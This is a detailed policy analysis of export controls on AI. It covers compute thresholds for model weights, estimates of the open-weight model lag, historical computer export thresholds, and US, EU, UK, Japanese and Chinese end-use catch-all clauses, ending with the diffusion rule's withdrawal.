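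Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but change what counts toward them. They would include large amounts of fine-tuning, and would multiply the compute of a model built from another by up to ten. The second change would put a distilled model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations above the threshold. Both changes require knowing how the developer made the model. That information would be in an American company's records, but a foreign company that had distilled an American model without permission would have reason to hide it.

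### Small models built for one purpose

Gupta and Reddie object to the idea that danger grows with compute. They report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on small computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an Nvidia H200, an advanced data center chip. They also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training models to find the radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. A model trained on it would be useful to a navy at war but would take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

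Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations in fields including biology, audio and game-playing, and found none. A specialized model for designing proteins could therefore be dangerous and still fall below the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations by a factor of ten or more. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had allowed for this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The diffusion rule had no separate threshold for these models.

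Gupta and Reddie's examples show that a compute threshold misses some weapons, but not that it fails at its intended purpose. BIS designed it to control general-purpose models that could help many kinds of attacker with many kinds of task. A military targeting system is an old export control problem, which governments can address through control list entries for military equipment or through end-use controls. The objection is stronger against treating the threshold as sufficient on its own. Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy gradually came to treat it that way because chips and operations were easy to count, while nobody had settled which harms the controls were supposed to prevent.

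### How many models are above the line

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 known models exceeded 10^25 training operations at the end of 2024, and none exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 but only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch's notes give a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below 10^26. Epoch gives no figure for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

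The number has almost certainly risen since, but outsiders can't say by how much because developers keep the details private. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. BIS set its threshold above every model that existed at the time, but on this forecast it would cover dozens by the end of 2028, many of them several years old and unremarkable.

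BIS had anticipated this, and its floating floor was supposed to release closed-weight models from control as open-weight models caught up. Whether it would have worked depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed-weight ones.

### The open-weight lag

The US government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the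 gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then converted the models' abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it more than 90% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier in DeepSeek's own evaluation, but in CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

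Other estimates are mostly shorter. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, using an index built from many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only cyber skills and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, UK AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 most closely matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with the same Anthropic model and estimated a lag of about six months, according to the National Law Review.

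Kimi K3 then seemed to close most of the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison run by the evaluator Arena. Its weights were published on 27 July (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). But the two governments' joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. A model can be close to the frontier at building web pages and well behind at breaking into computers, so there is no single lag to measure.

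### What the floor would have released by late 2026

By late 2026, the preamble's test for the floor, which compared how powerful models were, would have given very different results from the binding text's test, which compared training compute.

Under the preamble's test, any closed-weight model weaker than the best open-weight model would have been free of control, however much compute its training took. If open-weight models were four to eight months behind, the best of them in mid-November 2026 would have matched the closed-weight frontier of between mid-March and mid-July. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, the two models that Epoch put above the compute threshold, would have been free much earlier. Both came out before GPT-5 and were probably weaker than it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched GPT-5 by April. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, within the range, so their status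 would have depended on which estimate of the lag BIS accepted.

If BIS had chosen Kimi K3 as the most advanced published model, the binding text would have required an estimate of the operations used to train it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but, like most very large models, uses only some of them for each token. Training operations can be estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate reaches 10^26 only if the model uses about 560 billion parameters per token, a fifth of the total. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, used about 3 percent. At that rate, training K3 would have taken about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and even twice the data would have left it far below 10^26.

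These inputs are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of six to change the result. The floor would probably have been below the threshold and so had no effect. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 would still have needed a license in November 2026, even though anyone could download a better model.

Published models that took more compute would not necessarily have raised the floor. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 (The Decoder, *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*), but Epoch puts that model's training compute at only 3 × 10^25. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports a promise to do the same for Grok 3, which is well above the line. Under the binding text, however, BIS had to start from the most advanced published model, and by 2026 that was no longer Grok 3. Even if it had been, the floor would have depended on how much compute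 an equally good model would need with the most efficient published methods, which is likely to be much less than xAI used.

### The computer thresholds of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of high-performance computers by "composite theoretical performance," which manufacturers calculated from a machine's specifications and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like training compute, this was a single number that exporters could calculate themselves, and the government had to keep changing the threshold.

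GAO tracked the changes in licensing thresholds in a series of reports. In 1996, sales to countries such as China, India or Russia needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military customers and above 7,000 for civilian customers. By August 2000 the threshold was 28,000 for both. The government raised it to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 in January 2002, 95 times the 1996 military threshold. Ordinary business computers kept exceeding the threshold, and American manufacturers did not want to apply for licenses to sell products that would soon be commonplace.

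The measure had a second weakness, which raising the threshold could not fix. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO concluded that controls on individual machines no longer kept computing power from countries of concern, because a buyer could link many smaller uncontrolled computers. Two years later, in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*, GAO criticized the government for raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without properly analyzing what foreign militaries could do with the machines it was releasing from control. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts high-precision arithmetic and weights processor types differently.

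Training compute is in some ways a weaker basis for control than MTOPS, which at least measured the machine the customer would receive. Training compute reflects how the developer made the model, and two models with the same figure can differ widely in what they do. The floating floor was an improvement in principle because it would have adjusted the threshold without a new rule each time. But officials would still have had to assess the best available model, and GAO complained in 2002 that the government had not done that kind of analysis well.

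### Thresholds that trigger duties

Several other laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra obligations, but none requires a license to send a model abroad.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk"; the developer must evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
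| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publication of safety information and reports of critical incidents, usually within 15 days; the heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

The European threshold is ten times lower than the other two. It is also easier to correct, because crossing it creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below it and change the threshold as methods improve. SB 53 counts the compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training. The EU Act does too, at least when the fine-tuning is meant to make the model more capable.

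A mistake does less harm under these laws than under an export control. If the threshold of 10^26 operations covers a harmless model, its developer in California has to publish some unnecessary documents. Under the diffusion rule, the same developer would have lost most of its foreign market for the weights. A measure that is off by a factor of two or more may therefore be acceptable for these laws but too crude for an export control.

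### Testing capability instead

An early draft of California's SB 1047 included a performance threshold. It would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers could not have avoided it by training more efficiently. The legislature removed this threshold from the final version, which relied on operations and cost, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

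Gupta and Reddie would drop compute as the main trigger for controls. They define AI weaponization by a system's intended use or immediate capabilities, so a model that can design new pathogens counts regardless of its developer's intent. They propose measuring this with benchmarks for specific military and criminal uses, which evaluators would keep updating. Such tests could flag small targeting models as well as large language models, and would not flag a large model without dangerous capabilities.

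CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that a government can run such tests, but that the results depend on who runs them. A developer that chose its own benchmarks could make a model look stronger, as DeepSeek's results did. Under an export control, it would instead have an incentive to make the model look weak. CAISI guarded against selective reporting by committing to its benchmarks in advance and including some that were not public. It also had to set limits, such as how much computation a model could use on each task, and a higher limit might have produced a higher score. An exporter needs to know whether its product requires a license, and would find it hard to plan if the answer could change with the test.

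Using compute as a first filter avoids some of these difficulties. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a certain number of operations for testing, and only models that showed dangerous abilities would need a license. Pistillo and Villalobos describe compute thresholds in much this way, as a means of selecting models for closer examination. A government could then set the threshold low, because crossing it would lead to a test rather than a ban. At 10^25 operations, for instance, it would have had to examine about 33 models up to mid-2025, a manageable number. This threshold would also catch some models that better algorithms or distillation had kept below 10^26. It would still miss the specialized biology and targeting models, so a government worried about those would need a separate rule.

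## How end-use and end-user catch-all clauses work

A catch-all clause can cover a small targeting model as easily as a leading language model because it does not depend on measuring the model. Governments wrote the first catch-all clauses for factory equipment, and most of the wording still reflects that.

### Unlisted goods and the first catch-alls

Until about 1990, governments tried to stop the spread of weapons technology mainly by restricting exports of listed items. A buyer who could not get a listed machine could often order a similar one that fell just outside the list's description, or build a plant from ordinary pumps, valves and machine tools. Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the 1980s with the help of a West German company. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found that Iraq had equipped its weapons programs partly with ordinary industrial goods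 from Western suppliers. Governments could hardly list all such goods, because nearly all buyers use them for harmless purposes.

The United States responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) describes the initiative's August 1991 rules, which restricted Americans' activities as well as their exports. Even transporting goods for a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile program could require a license. The European Union included a catch-all clause in its first common dual-use regulation in 1994, and groups of supplier states later committed their members to adopting such clauses.

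### The US clauses

The American clauses are in Part 744 of the EAR. Most of them cover any item "subject to the EAR," whether or not it is on a control list. This includes nearly all commercial goods, software and technology in the United States or of American origin. Published software and technology are not subject to the EAR, so these clauses do not restrict sending someone an open-weight model that anyone can download.

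The table sets out the main clauses, mostly as they appear in BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). BIS has since changed some of the country lists.

| Clause | Items | Places | What the exporter has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (744.2) | Anything subject to the EAR | All countries except a list of exempt ones | The item will be used in nuclear explosive activities |
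| Missiles and drones (744.3) | Anything subject to the EAR | Country Group D:4; almost worldwide if they are for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | The item will be used to design, make, operate or maintain them |
| Chemical and biological weapons (744.4) | Anything subject to the EAR | Worldwide | The item will be used to design, make, stockpile, operate or maintain them |
| Support by US persons (744.6) | Services, and items not subject to the EAR | Varies with the weapon or user | The service may assist, or the item will be used in, a weapons program or military intelligence |
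| Military (744.21) | Certain items on the control list | Three countries in 2021, six by 2024 | The item is intended for a military use or user |
| Military intelligence (744.22) | Anything subject to the EAR | China, Russia, Venezuela and Country Groups E:1 and E:2 | The item is intended, at least partly, for military intelligence |
| Entity List (744.11) | Whatever each entry specifies | Wherever a listed entity is a party to the deal | Nothing |

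The chemical and biological clause has the widest geographical scope. If a developer knows that a customer will use its model to design a biological weapon, it needs a license to send the weights even to a close ally. BIS considers each application individually and refuses it if the export would contribute materially to the weapon.

Section 744.3 applies to rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers in Group D:4, the countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including China. It also applies to rockets and drones of any range that will deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, with an exception for the government nuclear programs of NATO's nuclear powers. An exporter also needs a license if it knows its product will go into a drone in a D:4 country but cannot find out the drone's range.

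Catch-all clauses can have drafting gaps, just as lists do. Until 2021, the weapons clauses applied to the "use" of a weapon, which the EAR defined as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Because the definition joined the six activities with "and," an end use had to involve all of them to count. A company that only repaired a missile system could have argued that its work was not "use." BIS replaced "use" in the clauses with the six activities joined by "or."

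Section 744.6 applies to US persons, which under the EAR include American citizens and companies, wherever they are. It covers performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist a weapons program or a military-intelligence body in the places it covers, even if no export or American product is involved. This clause fits API access better than any other in Part 744, because an American developer that answers a customer's queries is providing a service whether or not anything leaves the country. In its 2024 proposal, BIS described a longstanding policy of not applying the clause to activities involving published information. Under that policy, an American engineer could help a foreign customer with an open-weight model more freely than with a closed one, though it is uncertain how far the exclusion extends to tailored help.

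The military clause applies only to certain items on the control list. BIS expanded it in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020). Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, government intelligence bodies and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses. A Chinese army unit is a military end user, but the clause would not stop an exporter from sending it weights that match no list entry.

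In 2024 BIS proposed extending the clause to every item subject to the EAR and to all of Country Group D:5 plus Macau. That would have covered model weights of any size. A later Commerce Department agenda still listed the change as a proposed rule, with a target date of August 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

BIS created section 744.22 in 2021 to close part of the same gap. It covers any item, but only for the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of armed forces and national guards. BIS named some of them, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain countries that the United States designates as supporters of terrorism or embargoes on its own, such as Iran and Cuba. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. In June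 2026, BIS cited this section in its letter about Anthropic's models.

The Entity List is a published list of foreign companies, institutions and people, and each entry specifies which items need a license. BIS can add an entity if it has reasonable cause to believe that the entity has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. An exporter needs a license for those items whenever a listed entity is a party to the transaction, even if nothing about the order seems suspicious. This makes the list easier to follow than the other clauses, but listed entities can also evade it more easily by setting up new companies.

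### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, knowledge includes both positive knowledge of a fact and awareness of a high probability that it is true. The government can infer that awareness when an exporter consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. The regulations do not specify how high the probability must be.

Under a catch-all clause, whether a delivery is lawful depends on what the exporter knew when it sent the item. If a developer sends weights to an apparently ordinary software company and discovers a year later that the company works for a missile program, the first delivery was still lawful, but the discovery affects whether the next one would be.

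BIS publishes a list of red flags to help companies judge what they ought to notice. Examples include a customer that refuses to explain how it will use a product, declines the usual installation and training, or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. Another is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. For an AI developer, a red flag might be a farming company that wants a model to run offline on a fast-moving aircraft.

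A company that sees no red flags can generally rely on what its customer tells it and has no duty to investigate. If it sees one, it must ask questions, and the sale can go ahead if the answers resolve the concern. Otherwise, the company must either drop the deal or give BIS the facts and apply for a license. It can't tell its sales staff to avoid awkward information, because BIS treats that as evidence of knowledge.

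This puts the heaviest duties on companies that look closely at their customers. A developer that reviews how people use its model will find more red flags than one that keeps no records, and must then act on them. The rule against deliberate avoidance only partly offsets this, because a company can have legitimate reasons, such as customers' privacy, for not collecting the information.

### Notice from the government

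The government can impose a license requirement without showing that the exporter knew of a restricted end use or end user. The Export Control Reform Act allows the Commerce Secretary to notify a person individually that specific transactions need a license. Under section 744.22, officials need only find an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence in one of the listed countries will get or use the item, directly or through someone else. The government usually gives this notice in an "is informed" letter, but it can also publish it in the Federal Register or amend the regulations.

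Under the US-persons clause, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give individual notice for BIS. The notice may be oral, but a signed written version must follow within two working days. If a shipment is already on its way when the notice arrives, the exporter has to stop until it has a license. A company can't treat the absence of a letter as permission, because it still has to act on what it knows.

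Since 2021 BIS has had a similar power for the Entity List. It can require a license for sales to an unlisted company if there is an unacceptable risk that the company is a front for a listed one. This lets BIS act on intelligence about one buyer without publishing that intelligence.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The government does not publish them, and they often come before wider public rules. In August 2022, for instance, officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to send its most advanced chips to China because of the risk of military use. BIS published its general rules on advanced chips that October.

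A letter can serve as a temporary list control. Officials describe a product and a group of destinations, and the exporter must apply for a license even for customers it has no reason to suspect. The legal basis is still the risk of a particular end use, but in practice the company checks the product and the destination, as it would for a listed item.

### The affiliates rule

Listing one company has traditionally left its legally separate subsidiaries free to buy. BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the affiliates rule. The rule automatically extended the restrictions on listed entities to any foreign company at least half owned by them. It also covered companies owned by parties on BIS's Military End-User List or by certain people and organizations under Treasury sanctions.

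National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the ownership test adds together listed entities' stakes, so a company is covered if one listed entity owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. The rule would not apply automatically to a company in which a listed entity owned 49 percent, even if that entity could appoint the whole board. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner subject to them has the smaller stake, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) notes.

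The rule had been in force for six weeks when the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 under a trade truce with China, which suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals in return. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule through 9 November 2026 and provided for its return the next day. BIS has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce. BIS has not repealed or revised the rule, and according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

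The Affiliates Rule came with Red Flag 29, which applied when an exporter knew that a listed party owned part of its customer but didn't know how much. The exporter had to find out or apply for a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells companies that this duty continues despite the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with the stay, which covers the rule's changes to Part 732 of the EAR, where BIS publishes its red flags. A careful exporter would investigate anyway, since a large stake held by a listed entity is an obvious sign of possible diversion.

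### The EU regulation

The EU's catch-all clauses are in Regulation 2021/821, whose text EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* reproduces. Annex I to the regulation is the common list of controlled items. Article 4 covers items that are not on it, for three kinds of use:

- in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles capable of delivering them
- for a military end use, if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo
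- as parts for military items that someone exported from an EU country without authorization

The second use covers only three activities: building an item into listed military equipment; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment; and using unfinished products in a factory that makes it. Selling an ordinary product to an army for its offices does not count.

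The embargo condition also means that, on a strict reading, the military part of Article 4 does not cover China, the main target of the American clauses. The regulation counts only embargoes that rest on a formal decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration that its leaders made in 1989.

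Under the first of Article 4's three triggers, an exporter needs authorization if the national authority informs it that an item is or may be intended for one of these uses. Under the second, an exporter that is itself "aware" of such a use has to notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorization. In the United States, an exporter with such knowledge needs a license without waiting for the authority to decide. The EU regulation does not define awareness, so it is unclear whether awareness of a high probability is enough, as it is under the EAR.

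The third trigger applies only in member states that choose to adopt it. It requires authorization when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a listed use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022), seven of the 27 member states had adopted it by February 2022: Austria, Croatia, Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Belgium had adopted it in the Flemish and Walloon regions. Germany, France and Italy had not adopted it.

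Article 5 applies the same three triggers to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may serve internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The items must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. A general-purpose language model would not qualify, even if a police force used it to read intercepted messages, but a version built for that purpose might. Under Article 5, a national decision can also become a common one if all member states agree that essentially identical transactions need authorization. The European Commission then publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations.

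Article 8 covers technical assistance, such as training, repairs and advice. It controls assistance with listed items for the uses named in Article 4, and member states may extend it to unlisted items. It is narrower than the American clause on US persons, which covers services even when no listed item is involved.

Articles 9 and 10 allow one member state's export controls to extend to others. Under Article 9, a member state can require authorization for unlisted items, or prohibit their export, for reasons of public security or human rights. It can do so by adopting a national control list, which the Commission publishes. Under Article 10, another member state must require authorization for an item on that list if its own authority tells the exporter that the use may be of concern. A single country could therefore list model weights above some compute threshold, but exporters elsewhere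 in the EU would need authorization only if their own authority notified them.

### Whether weights are software or technology in EU law

The EU regulation treats sending software or technology abroad electronically as an export, along with making it available electronically to someone outside the EU. Annex I defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into executable form. It defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, which can take the form of technical data such as formulae, tables and specifications. Neither definition mentions model weights.

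Weights are numbers rather than instructions, which counts against calling them software. But a developer normally supplies them together with the code that runs them, and an authority could reasonably treat the two as one program. The case for calling weights technology depends more on how the customer uses them. Weights that help to operate or design a physical product, such as a drone, resemble a very large table of technical data about it. If the customer only wants a chatbot, it is harder to say which goods the weights relate to.

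A complete, working model seems to fit the software classification better. A company that sent only a file of weights, to be run with publicly available code, would have a stronger argument that it had exported neither software nor goods. That argument would be harder to make for weights sent on a hard drive, because the drive would go through customs as a physical good.

It is unclear whether "making available" covers API queries to a running model or only access that lets the customer download the program. A government that wants EU controls to cover API access would do better to amend the text than to rely on the wider reading.

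### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

The UK kept the EU's earlier regulation when it left the Union. In *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), as it applies in Great Britain, the Secretary of State replaces the national authority that informs the exporter. The clause on weapons of mass destruction otherwise closely follows the EU's. In 2022 the government widened the military control. The government can now require a license for unlisted items going to the military, police or security forces of an embargoed country, or to someone acting for them, but only by informing the exporter. It also added China to the countries the control covers, which avoids the doubt in the EU text.

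Japan has had a catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction since 2002 and one for conventional weapons since 2008. Either can apply when the exporter learns of the use or when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry notifies the exporter. The ministry also publishes a list of foreign organizations that raise concerns about weapons of mass destruction, which exporters can check. Japan long exempted exports to a group of trusted countries. Changes that took effect in October 2025 allow the ministry to issue notices about conventional weapons for exports to those countries too, to address goods that are sent on to other destinations. They also require exporters to check the end use of more items going to countries outside the group.

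China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, has a broader clause. Exporters need a license for an unlisted item if they know, should know or have been told by the authorities that it may endanger national security and interests or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. "National security and interests" could cover almost anything. Regulations on dual-use items added detail in December 2024, including a watch list of foreign buyers. China also restricts named end users, and in April 2025 it banned the supply of dual-use goods to 16 American companies, including the drone boat maker Saronic Technologies. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that China has extended its suspension of that ban for two months from 10 November 2026, alongside the suspension of the American affiliates rule. Exporters still have to apply for licenses.

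### One sale under two laws

Suppose a developer trains a closed-weight model with 5 × 10^25 operations, too few for the old ECCN 4E091 to cover, and licenses a copy of the weights to a mapping company in Malaysia. Nine months later, the developer learns that the company is adapting the model to guide attack drones with a range of 500 kilometers. The drone maker is in a Group D:4 country under American and European arms embargoes.

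If the developer is in California and saw no red flags when it signed the contract, the original export was lawful without a license. Once it knows about the drones, it needs a license under section 744.3 to send the mapping company an updated version for that project. Its engineers would also risk providing unlawful support if they helped the company with a different model of foreign origin. The EAR still apply to the copy in Malaysia, so the mapping company needs a US license to pass the weights on to the drone maker, although the United States may find that hard to enforce.

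Suppose instead that the drones have a range of 100 kilometers and carry only conventional explosives. If the developer knows this, the missile clause does not apply. The military clause doesn't apply either, because it covers only certain items on the control list and the weights are not on it. Unless the drone maker is on the Entity List or works for military intelligence, the developer may need no US license until BIS sends it a notice.

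A developer in Paris would first have to consider whether it had exported software or technology. If it had, then because the purchaser is in Malaysia, it would have to consider whether the drone maker's country was the "country of destination." It probably would be if the mapping company passed on the weights, but this is less clear if the company kept them and supplied only the results. Installing the model in a military drone counts as a military end use whatever the drone's range. Using the model to design the drone might not count, unless the authority regarded the model as analytical equipment. The American missile clause expressly covers design.

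Once aware of the use, the French developer would have to notify its authority before sending an update, and the authority would decide. If a developer only suspected the use, its duties would depend on where it was established. According to the 2022 list, a Dutch developer with grounds for suspicion needed authorization, but a French one did not. The regulation gives neither government control over the copy already in Malaysia, because it has no equivalent of the American rules on reexports between foreign countries.

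In both systems, the mapping company already has the weights before anyone has reason to act. If the export were machine tools, the next clause to apply might still block spare parts. Weights don't need spare parts, so a catch-all that takes effect after the first delivery can block only updates and help.

### How often governments use them

The US government does not publish its is-informed letters, so nobody outside it can count them. BIS has published a few estimates of the extra work its clauses create. It expected the 2021 changes, including the whole of section 744.22, to lead to no more than 40 additional license applications a year. It estimated that suspending the affiliates rule for a year would avoid 245 applications.

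Those figures are small, but they don't measure how many sales the clauses prevent. A company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply, and companies have to check many customers to find the few who need a license. The figures are also forecasts, which BIS made to estimate paperwork rather than the effect on trade.

Additions to the Entity List are public and come in bursts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 82 in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. BIS made none in the first half of 2026. Foreign companies are unlikely to have stopped posing risks for six months, and the pause came during the trade truce with China, which suggests that diplomacy affects how often the government uses the list, just as it has clearly affected the affiliates rule.

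In the EU, the authorities of each member state make the decisions. When they impose a requirement under Article 4, they must inform the other states through secure channels, unless they consider this inappropriate because of the nature of the transaction or the sensitivity of the information. Before approving a sale, a state must check whether another has refused an essentially identical one and, if so, consult it. This makes it harder for exporters to shop for a lenient authority, but the state can still approve the sale if it explains its decision to the others. The safeguard also works only after one state has noticed the problem and required authorization.

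### Objections to catch-all clauses

Exporters often know little about what happens after a sale. The Malaysian company in the example had a plausible business, and its contract with the drone maker would have been confidential. Defenders of catch-alls reply that an exporter is not liable for uses it had no reason to suspect, and that intelligence agencies can fill the gap through a notice. This is fair to the exporter but does little for security if the agencies don't know either. How much an AI developer knows depends on how it supplies the model. A developer that sells copies of its weights may see even less than a machine tool maker, whose customers come back for parts. A developer that offers an API can see the requests, although a single request rarely reveals who the final user is.

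A large company can employ people to research its customers' owners, but a start-up may have one person who does this alongside other work. The EU's procedure helps small firms because they can report what they know and leave the decision to officials. In the United States, a small firm can screen names against the government's free Consolidated Screening List and, if there are no red flags, doesn't need to do much more. This screening would offer less protection under the affiliates rule, because the list won't include the subsidiaries that the rule covers. Firms would have to trace shareholdings through several countries, which leading AI developers can afford but companies that fine-tune smaller models often can't. Many firms would probably refuse the customer instead.

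The most serious objection to catch-alls is the discretion they give officials. The regulations do not define an unacceptable risk, the letters are secret, and a competitor with a similar product may not receive one. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's rules from the usual requirement to invite public comment in advance. Governments answer that they need to act before a shipment leaves, and that publishing their reasons would expose sources and warn the buyer. This is convincing when a letter concerns one suspect customer, but much less so when it covers a whole product and every foreign buyer, since there is no particular suspect to warn. Just Security argues that Commerce could answer these doubts by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models are likely to face the same treatment.

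## The rule's withdrawal and the end-use controls on computing power that followed

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and told companies how the existing catch-all clauses could apply to AI training. Its new rules after that covered the computing power used to produce models and largely left out the weights. In November 2026, BIS repealed ECCN 4E091 in the same document that created an end-use control on data centers serving Chinese companies.

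### Who objected to the diffusion rule

Most of the public opposition was about chips. On the day BIS released the rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the limits on chip sales to some EU countries. They said the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity for it, not a risk. Poland, one of the 17 member states outside the favored group, also protested.

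Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, accused the Biden administration of drafting the rule in secret. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, said the rule would let officials control how American companies designed and sold their products around the world. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, predicted Chinese suppliers would take over the markets American companies could no longer serve freely.

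Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a narrower objection in February 2025. He wanted to keep the security standards for data centers but remove the quantity limits on middle-tier countries, which included Switzerland, India and Israel. He argued that customers there would turn to China if they couldn't count on getting enough American chips.

The rule's defenders answered that the quotas would not affect most buyers. A customer could receive 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year without a license. The White House described this as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs," the type of chip used to train most AI models, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Defenders also doubted that Chinese manufacturers could supply other countries, since they could not make enough advanced chips for China. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and wanted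 to lower the license-free limit, because smugglers could split large orders into small ones. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with good security obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

Nobody could test the prediction that customers would turn to China, because Commerce withdrew the rule before it restricted any sales.

The weights control attracted much less opposition than the chip control, although it was harsher on countries outside the favored group, which had a quota for chips but none for weights. This was probably because it had few immediate effects. BIS had set the threshold above existing models, exempted open weights and left foreign customers free to use closed-weight models through an API.

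Commerce could have kept the weights control and dropped the quotas, which would have met most of the companies' objections. But the control would have been much weaker without the quotas, because BIS had counted on them to stop countries from training their own models. It would still have restricted exports of finished models to companies that lacked the money or expertise to train their own.

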